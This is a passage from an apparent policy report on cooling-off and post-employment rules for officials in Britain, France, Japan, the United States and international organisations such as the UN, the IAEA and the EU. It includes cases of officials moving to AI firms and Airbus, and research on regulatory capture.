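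In his reply to Onwurah, the science minister Chris McDonald relied on the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, which deals with conflicts while members are in office. McDonald (2026) did not mention the Business Appointment Rules or name a conflict too serious to manage. He let Clifford stay as chair until 6 November under tighter terms, which banned new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic. He set out no conditions for after that date.

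### Salary, shares and promises

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares. A former official who holds them can gain from a favourable government decision long after a lobbying ban ends. The Business Appointment Rules for officials cover jobs and do not mention shareholdings. Sunak told ACOBA that he would give his pay from both companies to a charity he had founded with his wife, but neither letter mentions shares or share options. ACOBA did not discuss them in its letters on Booth-Smith and Case either.

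The rules cover unpaid work. In *Member of the Ethics Board, Electric Twin* (2026), the Civil Service Commission considered an unpaid, part-time role for Case. If he had bought shares in an AI company without working for it, the rules would apparently not have required him to apply.

Britain pays more attention to shares when people enter government than when they leave. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024) records that Clifford sold his shares in Faculty, a British AI company. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* states that the AI Security Institute's chair also had to declare private financial interests, including those of close family. Similar declarations from people who have left would show whether a former official still stood to gain from decisions about a company.

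Compliance depends mostly on promises. Microsoft, Anthropic, Invisible Technologies and UKAI all confirmed that they would respect the conditions. Anthropic added that it had set up internal procedures and that other staff would deal with the British government. ACOBA required Sunak to report any change to his role but set out no plan to check what he did in that role. ACOBA closed within days of publishing the letters.

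Only Clifford's temporary arrangement included regular reporting. ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on when it had used the safeguards and whether any problems had arisen. The government could insist on this because he still held a public post and his colleagues at ARIA could see his work there, but it had less opportunity to see what he did at Anthropic.

### France and Japan

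France's HATVP, unlike ACOBA, would have had the power to block Sunak's jobs. The HATVP objected when Cédric O, the former digital minister, wanted to join a technology company's board.

The French offence of joining a company one has overseen also covers investing in it or advising it. But the offence depends on past dealings with that particular company. It would not normally apply to a minister who wrote a national AI strategy, left office and bought shares in a start-up founded a month later.

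If the former minister also advised the start-up as a consultant, HATVP would have to examine the consultancy, but it could not demand the start-up's records to see whether the minister was respecting the reservations HATVP had set. HATVP's check on foreign influence would probably not cover an American AI company lobbying on its own behalf.

There seems to be no well-documented Japanese case of a senior official joining a leading AI developer. Lowe started at Anthropic the day after he left government, so he had presumably agreed to the job while still in office. A Japanese official of similar rank would have needed special permission to do that if his duties affected the company. Once at the company, he could have advised it on how to approach his old ministry, as long as he did not make the requests himself.

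## Do cooling-off periods change how officials behave, and what do they cost?

The next table sets the British, French and Japanese rules side by side.

| | United Kingdom | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Ministers, special advisers and Crown servants | Ministers, officials, soldiers, members of independent regulators and heads of large local authorities | Civil servants and defence personnel |
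| Who decides | Independent Adviser for ministers; usually the prime minister for the top two grades of official; departments for most others | HATVP for the most exposed posts; managers for most others | Nobody has to approve a job found after leaving; two commissions look for breaches |
| Legal force | Advice has no basis in law | HATVP's refusals bind; joining a company one recently oversaw is a crime | Bans are in law |
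| Length | Up to two years; normally one for lower grades | Three years; longer for some foreign work | No waiting period; two-year lobbying ban, permanent for contracts the person decided |
| Main penalties | Published letter; request that ministers repay severance | Up to three years in prison and a €200,000 fine; pension cuts | Discipline; fine of up to ¥100,000 for banned lobbying; prison if misconduct is involved |
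| Refusals | No overall figure; the defence ministry approved all 106 applications in three years | HATVP refused 4.9 per cent of moves to the private sector in 2025 | No refusal rate, because there is no general approval process |
| Military | The defence ministry decides; a minister approves jobs for the top ranks | A military ethics commission advises; the minister decides | Similar bans, but the ministry may find jobs for ranks up to colonel |

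The refusal figures are a poor measure of strictness because they leave out officials who drop their plans before applying. Suppose 20 officials in each of two countries want doubtful jobs. In the first country, ethics officers persuade 18 to drop their plans, and the reviewer refuses the other two. In the second, all 20 apply and the reviewer refuses five. The second country refuses more people but lets 15 doubtful moves go ahead, while the first allows none. The threat of prosecution probably keeps many of the most doubtful French cases from reaching HATVP, and some British officials with doubtful plans may never apply.

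A refusal also comes after the official has made the decisions that matter. To learn whether a rule changes those decisions, researchers have to look at what officials do while still in office.

### Two theories and some arithmetic

Economists disagree about how the hope of a company job affects an official. The regulatory capture hypothesis is that she may go easy on companies that might hire her. The schooling hypothesis is that she may enforce the rules more vigorously, because companies will pay well for somebody who has mastered them (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, *Closing the Revolving Door*, 2023).

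If the capture theory is right, a simple model shows how much a delay can do. Suppose Ruth would gain *W* from a job with the company that wins her radar tender, compared with her next best option. Favouring the company raises her chance of an offer by *p*. The rules delay the job by *T* years, and she values money a year from now at a fraction *d* of money today. The pull of the job on her decisions is then:

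*p* × *W* × *d*ᵀ

The next table uses a job worth an extra £200,000, a 30 per cent higher chance of an offer, and a *d* of 0.95.

| Rule | Calculation | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.3 × £200,000 | £60,000 |
| Two-year delay | £60,000 × 0.95² | £54,150 |
| Five-year delay | £60,000 × 0.95⁵ | £46,400 |
| Two-year delay that also cuts the job's value to £150,000 | 0.3 × £150,000 × 0.95² | £40,600 |
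| Two-year delay, with a one-in-four chance of a £160,000 penalty for favouritism | £54,150 − £40,000 | £14,150 |
| Permanent bar on joining the company | 0.3 × £0 | £0 |

A two-year delay reduces the official's incentive by only about a tenth, and the company could cancel the effect by raising the job's value to her from £200,000 to £221,600. The delay has a larger effect if the company mainly wants contacts that fade while she waits, or if she is close to retirement.

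A permanent bar removes the incentive completely, provided the company can't reward Ruth another way, such as with a consultancy. A penalty can remove most of it, but only if she thinks someone is likely to discover what she did.

Under the schooling theory, *p* is negative for a lenient official, because companies prefer to hire strict ones. The prospect of a company job then encourages Ruth to do her work well, and a delay weakens that encouragement too. Whether a cooling-off rule improves an official's conduct therefore depends first on whether employers reward strictness or leniency.

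### Do officials favour future employers?

Patent examiners in the United States seem to favour the law firms that later hire them. They decide whether inventors get patents, and many later join the firms that file inventors' applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked decisions on more than one million applications to the examiners' later employers. Examiners who left for a law firm had granted that firm 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents.

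The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, and the patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations, a common sign of lower quality. This makes it less likely that those firms were sending in better applications.

The examiners also seem to have favoured other potential employers. Their grant rates were 6.2 to 11 per cent higher for other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer. They also granted more patents to firms near their old universities, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring.

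This is strong evidence that hope of a job can affect decisions even if nobody has made an offer. It is weaker evidence about how large the effect would be in a radar tender. Supervisors often approve a junior examiner's many small decisions with little scrutiny, whereas Ruth makes one large decision, and the losing bidders have every reason to look for mistakes in it. Tabakovic and Wollmann also point out that explicit deals, tacit understandings and social norms would all produce the same pattern.

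Miller and Curry (2026) similarly found that American federal prosecutors who later left for private practice were more lenient towards corporate defendants than those who stayed. But the two groups may have differed from the start, since a lawyer who sympathises with companies may be both more lenient towards them and more likely to leave to defend them.

The evidence from financial regulators points the other way. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators. As Kalmenovitz and colleagues note, more people moved between regulators and the private sector when enforcement was intense. That fits the schooling theory, because a bank under strict supervision needs people who understand the rules. But it doesn't rule out favours, because a bank in trouble with its regulator also has more use for contacts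 there.

Evidence on lawyers is more direct. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, deHaan and colleagues found that law firms defending companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, hired the agency's harsher prosecutors. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) traced the full careers of senior federal regulators. Those who had moved between government and business enforced the rules more strictly than their colleagues and managed more complex regulations.

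These results are compatible with those on patents. An official can be strict with most companies, which builds her reputation, and still go easy on the one she hopes to join. Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect this because they compared how the same examiner treated different firms, rather than comparing strict examiners with lenient ones. Employers also want different things. A law firm can sell a former prosecutor's toughness and skill to its clients, whereas a company bidding for a single large contract may care more about winning it.

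### What employers gain

In *Regulatory capture in public procurement*, Asai, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2021) linked Japanese officials' moves to contractors with the government contracts those contractors won. They compared each firm with itself over time, so large firms' tendency to hire more officials and win more work can't explain the results. They found evidence consistent with firms giving officials jobs in return for more contracts. They concluded that these exchanges were not simple deals between one official and one firm, which fits what the education ministry scandal revealed about amakudari. If a ministry as a whole looks after the firms that hire its retirees, a rule aimed at the individual official's decisions will miss much of the exchange.

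*How Firms, Bureaucrats, and Ministries Benefit from the Revolving Door* (Incerti, 2025) uses the job reports that Japan began to require after its reform. The reports cover the first job after leaving government of every official who reported one between 2009 and 2019. About 6,100 officials went to profit-making firms and about 6,300 to non-profit or public corporations, many of which depend on government money.

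Incerti matched firms that hired a former official with similar firms that did not. The hiring firms' government loans rose relative to those of the other firms, and the gap was about ¥3 billion by the second and third years after the hire. It had disappeared by the fifth year. Only hires from the finance and economy ministries had this effect. Non-profits with former officials as directors also received more valuable government contracts, and the contract figures showed irregularities that forensic accountants look for.

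Japan's two-year lobbying ban was in force throughout this period, but the loans began to rise in the year of the hire. Perhaps the ban did not cover the contacts that mattered, or people ignored it. Some firms may also have already been planning to seek government loans and hired a finance official to help them apply. Incerti tested the results in several ways, but matching firms on their accounts cannot fully rule this out. In interviews, officials and executives told Incerti that former officials were valuable more for their connections than for their technical or managerial skills.

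Researchers disagree about how amakudari, the hiring of retired officials, affected Japan's banks. In *Did Amakudari Undermine the Effectiveness of Regulator Monitoring in Japan?*, Horiuchi and Shimizu (1998) modelled a long-running bargain in which regulators supervise banks less strictly and the banks hire retired regulators. In a version published in 2001, they compared more than 120 regional banks between 1977 and 1992, when the banks hired about 200 former officials, and concluded that amakudari had made banks less prudent.

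But *Monitoring the Monitors*, another study of Japanese banks, found that retired finance ministry and central bank officials tended to join banks that were already performing badly. The researchers considered whether the authorities placed their retirees there as a policy tool. If a ministry sends people to rescue weak banks, those banks will have both more retirees and worse results, even if no regulator has gone easy on them. In that case, a cooling-off rule would prevent a rescue rather than a corrupt bargain.

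American contractors also seem to gain from hiring former regulators. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, found that firms that do so are more likely to win government contracts, and think this is due more to the regulators' knowledge than to their connections. They also found that firms appointed 10.3 to 28.9 per cent more former regulators after a substantial tightening of the rules that applied to them.

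A former regulator's knowledge can be expensive for taxpayers. According to ProMarket's *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (2025), contracts that a firm won after appointing a former regulator were more than twice as likely to be renegotiated at a higher price. The effect was concentrated in simpler contracts, so technical difficulty doesn't explain it. A former regulator may know how an agency handles changes to a contract and who has to approve them. The firm can profit from that knowledge without anyone granting it a favour, and the knowledge might still be useful after a two-year wait.

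The public can also benefit when companies hire former officials. Incerti cites research by Barbosa and Straub in which Brazilian medical suppliers that hired former officials offered the government lower prices.

### Tests of the rules themselves

Evidence that the revolving door distorts officials' decisions does not prove that a cooling-off rule corrects them. Fewer researchers have tested the rules themselves, and most of those tested restrict lobbying or work on particular cases, so there is less evidence about waiting periods.

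American states adopted cooling-off rules at different times, so researchers can compare states that had just adopted them with states that had not. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) used this method to study electricity prices between 1960 and 1996. State commissioners regulate these prices and may later work for electricity companies. If the rules made commissioners less friendly to the companies, prices should have fallen.

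Prices for industrial customers fell by 5 to 9 per cent in the first four years, but the effect then disappeared. Prices for homes and shops did not change. Law and Long suggest that regulators eventually had to let companies pass on rising costs, and that the companies may have found other ways to influence regulators. Industrial customers may have gained because they could still hire former commissioners themselves.

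Even the temporary fall may be smaller than it looks. Law and Long estimate that industrial prices in these states were already about 3 to 4 per cent below the expected level in each of the five years before the law. Both those earlier differences and part of the later fall could be due to chance.

Research on municipal bonds, which American towns and cities sell to borrow money, is more encouraging. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, cite evidence that bonds became less complex after states restricted the jobs that officials who worked on them could take after leaving office. This may be because the banks that sell the bonds had less influence over their design. The finding is one of the few in which a rule seems to have changed what officials did in office.

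The most detailed test concerns senior officials in the American federal government. For a year after leaving, they may not ask their old agency for official action on anyone else's behalf, and they may not represent or advise foreign entities. This ban applies only to people whose basic pay reached a threshold ($172,400 in 2021), so an official who hopes to become a lobbyist can avoid it by earning slightly less.

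Kalmenovitz and colleagues examined nearly 22 million yearly pay records for federal employees from 2004 to 2021. In 33 of the 166 agencies they tested, unusually many people earned just below the pay threshold. At those agencies, about half of the people who would otherwise have earned slightly more stayed under it. An official who was nearly indifferent between staying under the threshold and going over it gave up about $6,400 a year by staying under.

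In the paper's basic model, the share of pay that such an official will give up is:

λθτ ÷ (*r* − μ)

Here λ is the yearly chance of a private offer, θ measures how attractive private work is compared with government work, and τ is the share of the private job's value that the ban destroys. The rate at which she discounts future money is *r*, and μ is her yearly pay growth. She will give up more pay if offers are frequent, companies pay well or the ban is severe. Kalmenovitz and colleagues could observe the pay people gave up, so they used the formula to work out how much people valued private jobs.

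The SEC provided a useful check because its staff did not come under the ban until April 2014. They began to cluster below the threshold only after that date. Clustering also increased at agencies that gained new powers over finance after the 2008 crisis, which presumably made their staff more attractive to banks.

So some officials will give up pay to keep access to their old agency. But there was no clear sign of this at the other 133 agencies, which employed most of the people in the sample. Staff there may have had few private offers, or may have thought a one-year ban too mild to be worth avoiding.

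Kalmenovitz and colleagues also used the change at the SEC to study behaviour in office. Their sample was 609 enforcement lawyers whose pay was within $5,000 of the threshold at some point between 2010 and 2017. After the ban took effect, lawyers just above the threshold brought more cases than those just below it, including more fraud cases and more cases that the defendant contested. This suggests that people with less to gain from a private job became tougher.

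A serious difficulty with this comparison is that the lawyers could choose which side of the threshold to be on. The share below it rose from 64 per cent before the change to 94 per cent afterwards. The few who remained above it may have been those who never planned to leave, and they might have been tougher even without the ban. The result supports the capture theory but doesn't establish that the ban changed how any particular lawyer behaved.

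Kalmenovitz and colleagues then used a fuller version of their model to estimate what other policies would do at the agencies where people clustered below the threshold.

| Change to the American rule | Leniency | Supply of people to government |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the one-year ban | Up 1.7% | Up 0.18% |
| Extend the ban to two years | Down 0.5% | Down 0.13% |
| Double the cost to officials of being lenient, through closer monitoring | Down 50.2% | Down 4.1% |

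The small effect of a longer ban is consistent with the calculation for Ruth's job offer. The effect is even smaller in this model because officials can avoid the ban by staying below the threshold, and those who do become slightly more lenient to make up for lost pay.

The large effect of monitoring deserves more caution. In the model, the cost to an official of being lenient is assumed to rise with the square of the leniency, so doubling that cost roughly halves leniency whatever the pay records contain. The model also doesn't specify how an agency would double the cost, or what the extra monitoring would require. It does support the more general point that officials can arrange their careers around a cooling-off rule but find it harder to escape somebody who checks their decisions.

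Other evidence suggests that people mostly obey these rules, or at least avoid breaking them openly. Fisman and colleagues studied state legislators between 1968 and 2022. After a state adopted a rule, the share who registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving fell by 3.9 percentage points, from 6.1 per cent, and the share who did so within two years fell by 5.4 points, from 9.4 per cent. These are large reductions, but a register only includes people who declare that they are lobbying, so it may omit a former legislator who advises lobbyists in private.

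### The price of the rules

A rule that makes later jobs harder to get also makes public office less attractive. Fisman and colleagues found that the average number of new candidates per state legislative race fell from 0.92 to about 0.78 after a state adopted such a rule. The probability that a candidate stood unopposed rose by 9.4 percentage points, from 31 per cent. Sitting legislators also became more likely to run again.

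Moderates and independents were the most likely to decide against running. Fisman and colleagues explain that people with strong political convictions will run regardless of what they expect to earn later, so a rule mainly discourages those who care less about ideology. The evidence on candidates' education was mixed. In Italy, by contrast, restrictions on later jobs were associated with better-educated local politicians. The Italian rules mostly covered jobs in state-owned companies and public bodies, and these jobs may have been especially attractive to politicians with few other prospects.

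Politicians are an imperfect guide to procurement officers or regulators, who don't have to win elections. The best estimate for officials comes from Kalmenovitz and colleagues, who calculate that a second year of restrictions would reduce the supply of recruits by only 0.13 per cent. But they took their figure for how strongly recruits respond to pay from other research instead of measuring it at these agencies. They also estimated only how many people would join, and a rule could do more harm by putting off a few of the best candidates.

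Bank regulators already find it hard to keep skilled people. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88 per cent of those who started in regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64 per cent of those who started in 2008. Lucca and colleagues, who drew these figures from workers' CVs, also found that the best-educated left soonest. They warn that limits on movement could make recruitment harder still. Their figures show that private employers compete strongly for these people, but do not measure how many would refuse a government job because of a cooling-off rule.

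Some employers in government see later jobs as part of what they offer. Incerti quotes the head of the British government's legal department as being "all in favor of the so-called revolving door" because it helps recruitment. The Ethics and Integrity Commission has warned that tougher British rules could deter talented people. In Japan, officials told Incerti that the promise of a later job was one of the few remaining ways to attract top graduates, who could earn far more in finance or technology. A government that removes that promise without raising salaries should expect to lose some of these graduates.

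Rules can also reduce expertise among the people who do join. Law and Long (2012) traced 97 state utility commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. The average commissioner had served under seven years, and those whom the law barred from working on their previous cases had served about three years less than the others. They were also much less likely to work in the private sector afterwards. *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that commissioners in states with such laws had less expertise.

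These findings are weaker than the ones on prices because they compare commissioners in different states, and the sample of 97 is small. A state with weak institutions might have both inexperienced commissioners and a scandal that led it to pass a law. The direction of the effect is still plausible, because a commissioner who can't use specialist knowledge in a later job has less reason to spend years acquiring it.

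The American pay threshold also discourages strong performers from advancing. The people who stayed below it had received nearly 30 per cent more promotions over their careers than colleagues on similar pay, but as they approached the threshold they began to accept fewer promotions and smaller rises. They were also more likely to leave. An agency may therefore lose some of its best managers because a rule applies only to people above a certain level.

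Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found the same behaviour among congressional staff. Under a 2007 law, those earning at least 75 per cent of a member's salary may not lobby their old employers for a year after leaving, and staff have kept their pay just below that level. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also cite evidence that fewer of the staff covered by this ban became lobbyists, but demand for staff not covered by it rose. Lobbying firms appear to have hired slightly less senior people in place of some senior ones. Britain and Japan also set stricter rules for higher ranks, so companies there could do the same.

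Like the British and Japanese lobbying bans, the American ban on contact still allows a former official to advise her new colleagues. A former SEC lawyer may not write to the SEC or attend her colleagues' meetings with its staff. But she may prepare her colleagues for those meetings, help draft what they send to the SEC, and discuss SEC matters with members of Congress.

A full waiting period would prevent this work if Ruth obeyed it, but somebody has to bear the cost. If she earns £80,000 a year, three months without work costs her £20,000 and two years costs her £160,000. She loses this money even if she has done nothing wrong. People with savings or a well-paid partner can afford to wait, while others may avoid government work or stay in a job they want to leave.

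Paying everyone who has to wait might be cheaper than it sounds. The British defence ministry's lists for the second half of 2025 include 18 people, which suggests about 36 a year. If each of them waited a year on £100,000, the cost would be £3.6 million, or about 1.5 per cent of the value of the ministry's latest contract with Palantir. Pay would do little to stop Ruth from favouring the radar company, but it would make the wait easier to enforce, because the ministry could stop paying her if she started work early.

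## What post-employment rules do international organisations have, and have they held?

Several international organisations restrict the jobs that staff may take after leaving, but they can do very little to anyone who ignores the restrictions. France can prosecute a former official, and a ministry that pays people during a cooling-off period can stop the payments. An international organisation has no criminal law, and its power to discipline or dismiss staff largely ends on the day they leave. Staff also have immunity from national courts for their official acts, so a prosecutor who suspected an official of favouring a future employer would normally need the organisation to waive that immunity first.

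The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2017), which reviews the management of UN bodies, concluded from the statements it collected that no organisation in the UN system had the legal power to enforce post-employment restrictions or the means to monitor what former staff did.

### What an organisation can still do

An organisation can refuse a former official something she still wants from it, such as another contract. It can penalise the company that hires her, if that company is a supplier. It can also write restrictions into employment contracts. The Joint Inspection Unit wanted all UN organisations to do this by the end of 2019 so that they would have a basis for legal action.

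The organisations only partly agreed. They replied in the United Nations' *Review of mechanisms and policies addressing conflict of interest* (2018) that UN pay includes nothing to compensate people for such a restriction. They said they had no resources to track leavers, and they feared that the clause would put off short-term experts whom other employers also wanted. They added that letters of appointment at the UN Secretariat already refer to the staff rules, including any restrictions on later jobs.

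The objection about pay is reasonable, but an organisation could meet it by paying former staff while they wait. Every rule these organisations already have is difficult to monitor, whether or not it appears in a contract. Even if a rule were in a contract, an organisation would probably have to sue in a national court to enforce it, and international organisations usually rely on their immunity to keep employment disputes out of those courts.

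National laws do little to fill the gap. The British, French and Japanese rules deal mainly with people leaving national posts, so they would seldom apply to a career UN official. They matter more for officials on loan from a government, who may return to it.

Administrative tribunals, which hear employment disputes in these organisations, mostly protect staff from their employer. In the UN system, staff must complete an internal appeal before going to a tribunal (Roscher and Miranda-Hita, 2023, *Review of the Internal Pre-Tribunal Stage Appeal Mechanisms*). An organisation cannot use the same route to sue former staff. But tribunals do decide how far post-employment restrictions can go. In a 2014 case, a European Union (EU) tribunal ruled that an institution may forbid a job that relates in some way to the person's last three years of work and could conflict, or be seen to conflict, with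 the institution's legitimate interests.

### Buying for the United Nations

The UN's main rules for departing staff are in *Post-employment restrictions* (2006), a bulletin that Kofi Annan issued as secretary-general. They cover only staff who participate personally and substantially in procurement, through any of 13 activities, from drafting a specification to auditing the purchase.

Suppose Ruth ran her coastal radar tender for a UN mission. For one year after leaving, she could not seek or accept a job, a consultancy fee or any other payment from a company she had dealt with over a purchase in her last three years at the UN. The ban includes companies that only sought the UN's business, so it would cover the losing bidders as well as the winner. For two years after leaving, she could not contact anyone at the UN on anyone else's behalf about purchases she had been responsible for. If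 the winner offered her a job while she still worked there, she would have to report the offer and stop dealing with the company until her head of office gave her instructions.

If Ruth took the job anyway, the UN would put a note on her file recommending that it never employ her again. That would worry a consultant who relies on UN contracts, but not someone starting a permanent job at a radar company. The company would have more to lose, since the UN could suspend or end its registration as a supplier.

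The United Nations' procurement division asks suppliers, in a notice on ethical behaviour called *Reminder*, not to offer jobs to staff covered by its post-employment rules for a year after they leave. Companies must also acknowledge a code of conduct before registering as suppliers, and the UN warns that breaking some of the code's provisions can make them ineligible for contracts.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of penalty works. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, makes its procurement staff wait two years before joining a supplier and includes the rule in its standard supplier contract. The UN Joint Inspection Unit found a few cases in which companies had lost their eligibility for hiring former UNICEF staff too soon. Neither UNICEF's personnel manual nor its standard employment contract mentioned the rule, so the company was more likely to know about it than the person it hired.

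The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear sites, also has a two-year rule. Its head of procurement told the inspectors that suppliers working in the same technical field may not hire former staff during that time. Former staff who start their own companies must also wait two years before bidding for the agency's work. Consultants who have worked for a supplier may not evaluate it for the IAEA until a year after they leave.

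| Organisation | Who must comply | Restriction after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| UN Secretariat | Staff involved in procurement | One year before working for a company they dealt with; two years without contacting the UN about their old purchases |
| UNICEF | Procurement staff | Two years before joining a supplier |
| IAEA | Former staff | Two years before joining a supplier in the same technical field |
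| EU institutions | All staff | Two years in which they must report new jobs, which the institution can forbid or restrict |
| EU institutions | Senior staff | In principle, one year without lobbying former colleagues on their old work |

The UN rules have large gaps. Penalties for suppliers do not affect a company that the organisation inspects but never buys from. The 2006 bulletin also leaves out staff who have no part in procurement, such as policy advisers, who are covered only by a general standard against taking improper advantage of a former post. The rules may not cover outside consultants at all. A former consultant to the UN's intellectual property agency went to work for one of its suppliers without breaking any rule.

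### The European Union's wider rule

The EU's restrictions cover the whole staff. Under article 16 of its Staff Regulations, as the European Commission (2022) summarises it, former officials must report any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. Their old institution can approve the job, approve it with conditions or forbid it. For twelve months, former senior officials should also, in principle, not lobby their old institution's staff on matters they handled in their last three years. The EESC (2025), an EU advisory body, notes that the article also applies to temporary and contract staff.

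This is closer to the French system than to the UN's, because the institution reviews each case and can refuse permission, though it seldom does. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Epic fail of EU institutions in implementation of conflict of interest rules* (2020), a statement by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, calls the rejection rate "staggeringly low". As in France, that rate leaves out anyone who dropped a plan before applying. An application can also be approved by default if the institution does not reply in time, which rewards slow or incomplete applications. After an inquiry into the Commission in 2017, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, suggested quick decisions so that nobody would gain approval just because 30 days had passed, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024).

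### From the European Defence Agency to Airbus

Jorge Domecq's move to Airbus tested these rules. He was chief executive of the European Defence Agency (EDA), which helps EU governments develop and buy military equipment together. The EDA has its own staff regulations, but the relevant article is very similar to article 16. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on how the European Defence Agency handled the applications*, published in July 2021, reconstructs the case from the agency's files. It does not name Domecq, but Agence Europe (2021) does.

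Domecq left on 31 January 2020 and told the agency that he was returning to his country's foreign ministry. On 28 July he asked it to approve two jobs, as head of public affairs at Airbus Spain and as strategic adviser to Airbus Defence and Space. Three days later the agency replied that he had not explained how Airbus would deal with conflicts of interest, and that it could not decide before his planned start date.

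He signed a contract on 17 August and began to draw a salary without waiting for the agency's approval. He sent the missing details on 31 August and started work the next day. The agency had 30 working days from the original application to decide, and if it did not respond in that time, the application would count as approved. Only four of those days were left. The agency's staff committee worried about how the affair would look to staff and outside partners. On 7 September the agency approved both jobs with conditions.

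| Condition | Ended | The Ombudsman's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No contact with Airbus's Brussels office on EDA matters | 31 January 2022 | He could still discuss other EU institutions with that office, and other parts of Airbus also dealt with the agency |
| No part in Airbus decisions or tasks concerning the EDA's activities | 31 January 2022 | The agency could not check whether he obeyed |
| No lobbying of EDA staff on his old responsibilities | 31 January 2021 | It ended a year before the others and did not cover staff at other EU institutions |

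The lobbying ban lasted less than five months from the date of the decision, because the agency counted the year from his departure.

Domecq had also broken the rules by starting without approval. He took full responsibility at a hearing, and the agency issued a warning because it thought disciplinary proceedings would be disproportionate. EUobserver's *EU Defence Agency chief turned lobbyist broke conduct rules* reports that he had signed the conduct code he broke into force himself.

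The agency had some arguments on its side. It had awarded Airbus Defence and Space two satellite communications contracts in 2019, but Domecq's deputy had signed them. Domecq said his public affairs job concerned only Spain and that he would not lobby EU bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Airbus’ direct and indirect lobbying* (2021) objects that Spain helps to run the agency, since defence ministers sit on its board and decide its budget and work programme. Domecq could therefore have lobbied the Spanish government about the agency without speaking to its staff.

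The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, was more concerned about the job of strategic adviser, which included advising on Airbus's strategy towards the EU and NATO. She concluded that the agency should have forbidden it and that not doing so was maladministration. She also criticised the agency for not finding out when Airbus first raised the jobs with him. The agency had assumed this happened after he went back to the ministry, and it did not ask him even after she suggested it. Nobody has therefore established whether he knew about the jobs while in office.

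When O'Reilly asked how the agency would enforce its conditions, it replied that it had "neither the resources nor the competence" for systematic monitoring. She recommended that in future it forbid senior staff from taking certain jobs for a set period, such as two years, and that it tell applicants for senior posts which jobs it might forbid. Neither recommendation affected the jobs Domecq already had.

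The agency accepted both recommendations but disputed the criticism, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision in case OI/3/2021/KR*, which closed the case in January 2022. It asked the Ombudsman to explain more precisely when it should forbid a job, and how it could enforce restrictions when it could not even reduce a former employee's pension. It also began to consider issuing new guidelines, appointing an ethics officer (though it had no money for one) and limiting access to confidential files for staff who report that they are leaving for another job.

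O'Reilly replied that if a senior person's new job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the agency's interests, the agency should forbid it for a time unless it can set conditions that it can credibly monitor and enforce. For an organisation that admits it cannot monitor conditions inside a company, this comes close to a general ban on senior staff joining companies they have dealt with. Such a ban is easier to check than conditions, but it is hard on temporary staff, who receive no transitional allowance from the agency and, unlike Domecq, may have no ministry to return to.

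She also suggested some easier steps. The agency could tell its staff about the conditions, publish senior leavers' new jobs promptly so that journalists and campaigners could monitor them, and send its decision to the Commission and the Council, which represents EU governments. These steps would help expose forbidden lobbying, but they would reveal little about the advice Domecq gave inside Airbus.

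### Who should judge EU staff?

In 2024 the EU created an ethics body shared by its main institutions, but it covers only their members, such as commissioners and members of the European Parliament. Alemanno, a law professor who founded the campaign group The Good Lobby, argues in *The EU's Blind Spot on Staff Ethics* (2026) that this leaves career staff under the control of whichever institution employs them.

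The Parliament had wanted the new body to cover staff. The Commission resisted, arguing that the Staff Regulations already set identical rules for the whole EU civil service. Alemanno notes that the Commission's latest report on those regulations records no change in the law since 2014 and no ethics rules adopted jointly by the institutions.

The EU's auditors also gave the Commission some support, reporting in 2019 that the institutions they examined had largely adequate ethical frameworks. But they assessed the rules and procedures, not how well the institutions applied them. They also found that almost 70 per cent of staff knew little or nothing about how to report unethical conduct, and that only about a third believed the institutions protected people who reported it.

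The Commission's defence does not really answer Alemanno's complaint. Identical rules can still produce different decisions if officials at each institution apply them to their own former colleagues. British ministries that vet their own staff have the same weakness. The Ombudsman provides some outside scrutiny, but in Domecq's case she could only recommend changes, and she did so a year after he had started work.

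Alemanno is most worried about officials who take unpaid leave to work for companies connected with their old duties. They need permission, and their institution must not allow them to lobby it if this could conflict with its interests. Their position is awkward because they work for a company while keeping a place in the institution. But the institution has more power over them than over people who have left for good, since they are still its officials and may want to come back.

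### Seven years and out

Governments, like companies, can capture an international organisation. A diplomat on its governing body might be lenient with its managers in the hope of a job there. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, therefore makes delegates on its governing body wait 24 months before they join the staff. The OECD makes its delegates wait 12 months, and applies the same wait to staff who want to represent their governments on its council.

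Some organisations go further and limit how long staff can stay. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that countries keep their promise to give up these weapons, limits most of its professional staff to seven years. The rule dates from July 1999 (OPCW, 2019). *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023) explains that it exempts language staff and does not apply to support staff. The IAEA also has a seven-year limit.

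A tenure limit spreads posts among more countries and stops one government from keeping its own national in a key job for decades. It also makes the organisation lose experienced staff quickly. If everyone served exactly seven years and departures were evenly spread, a seventh of the staff would leave each year, and the average staff member would have served three and a half years. An organisation with 210 such posts would have to replace 30 specialists a year.

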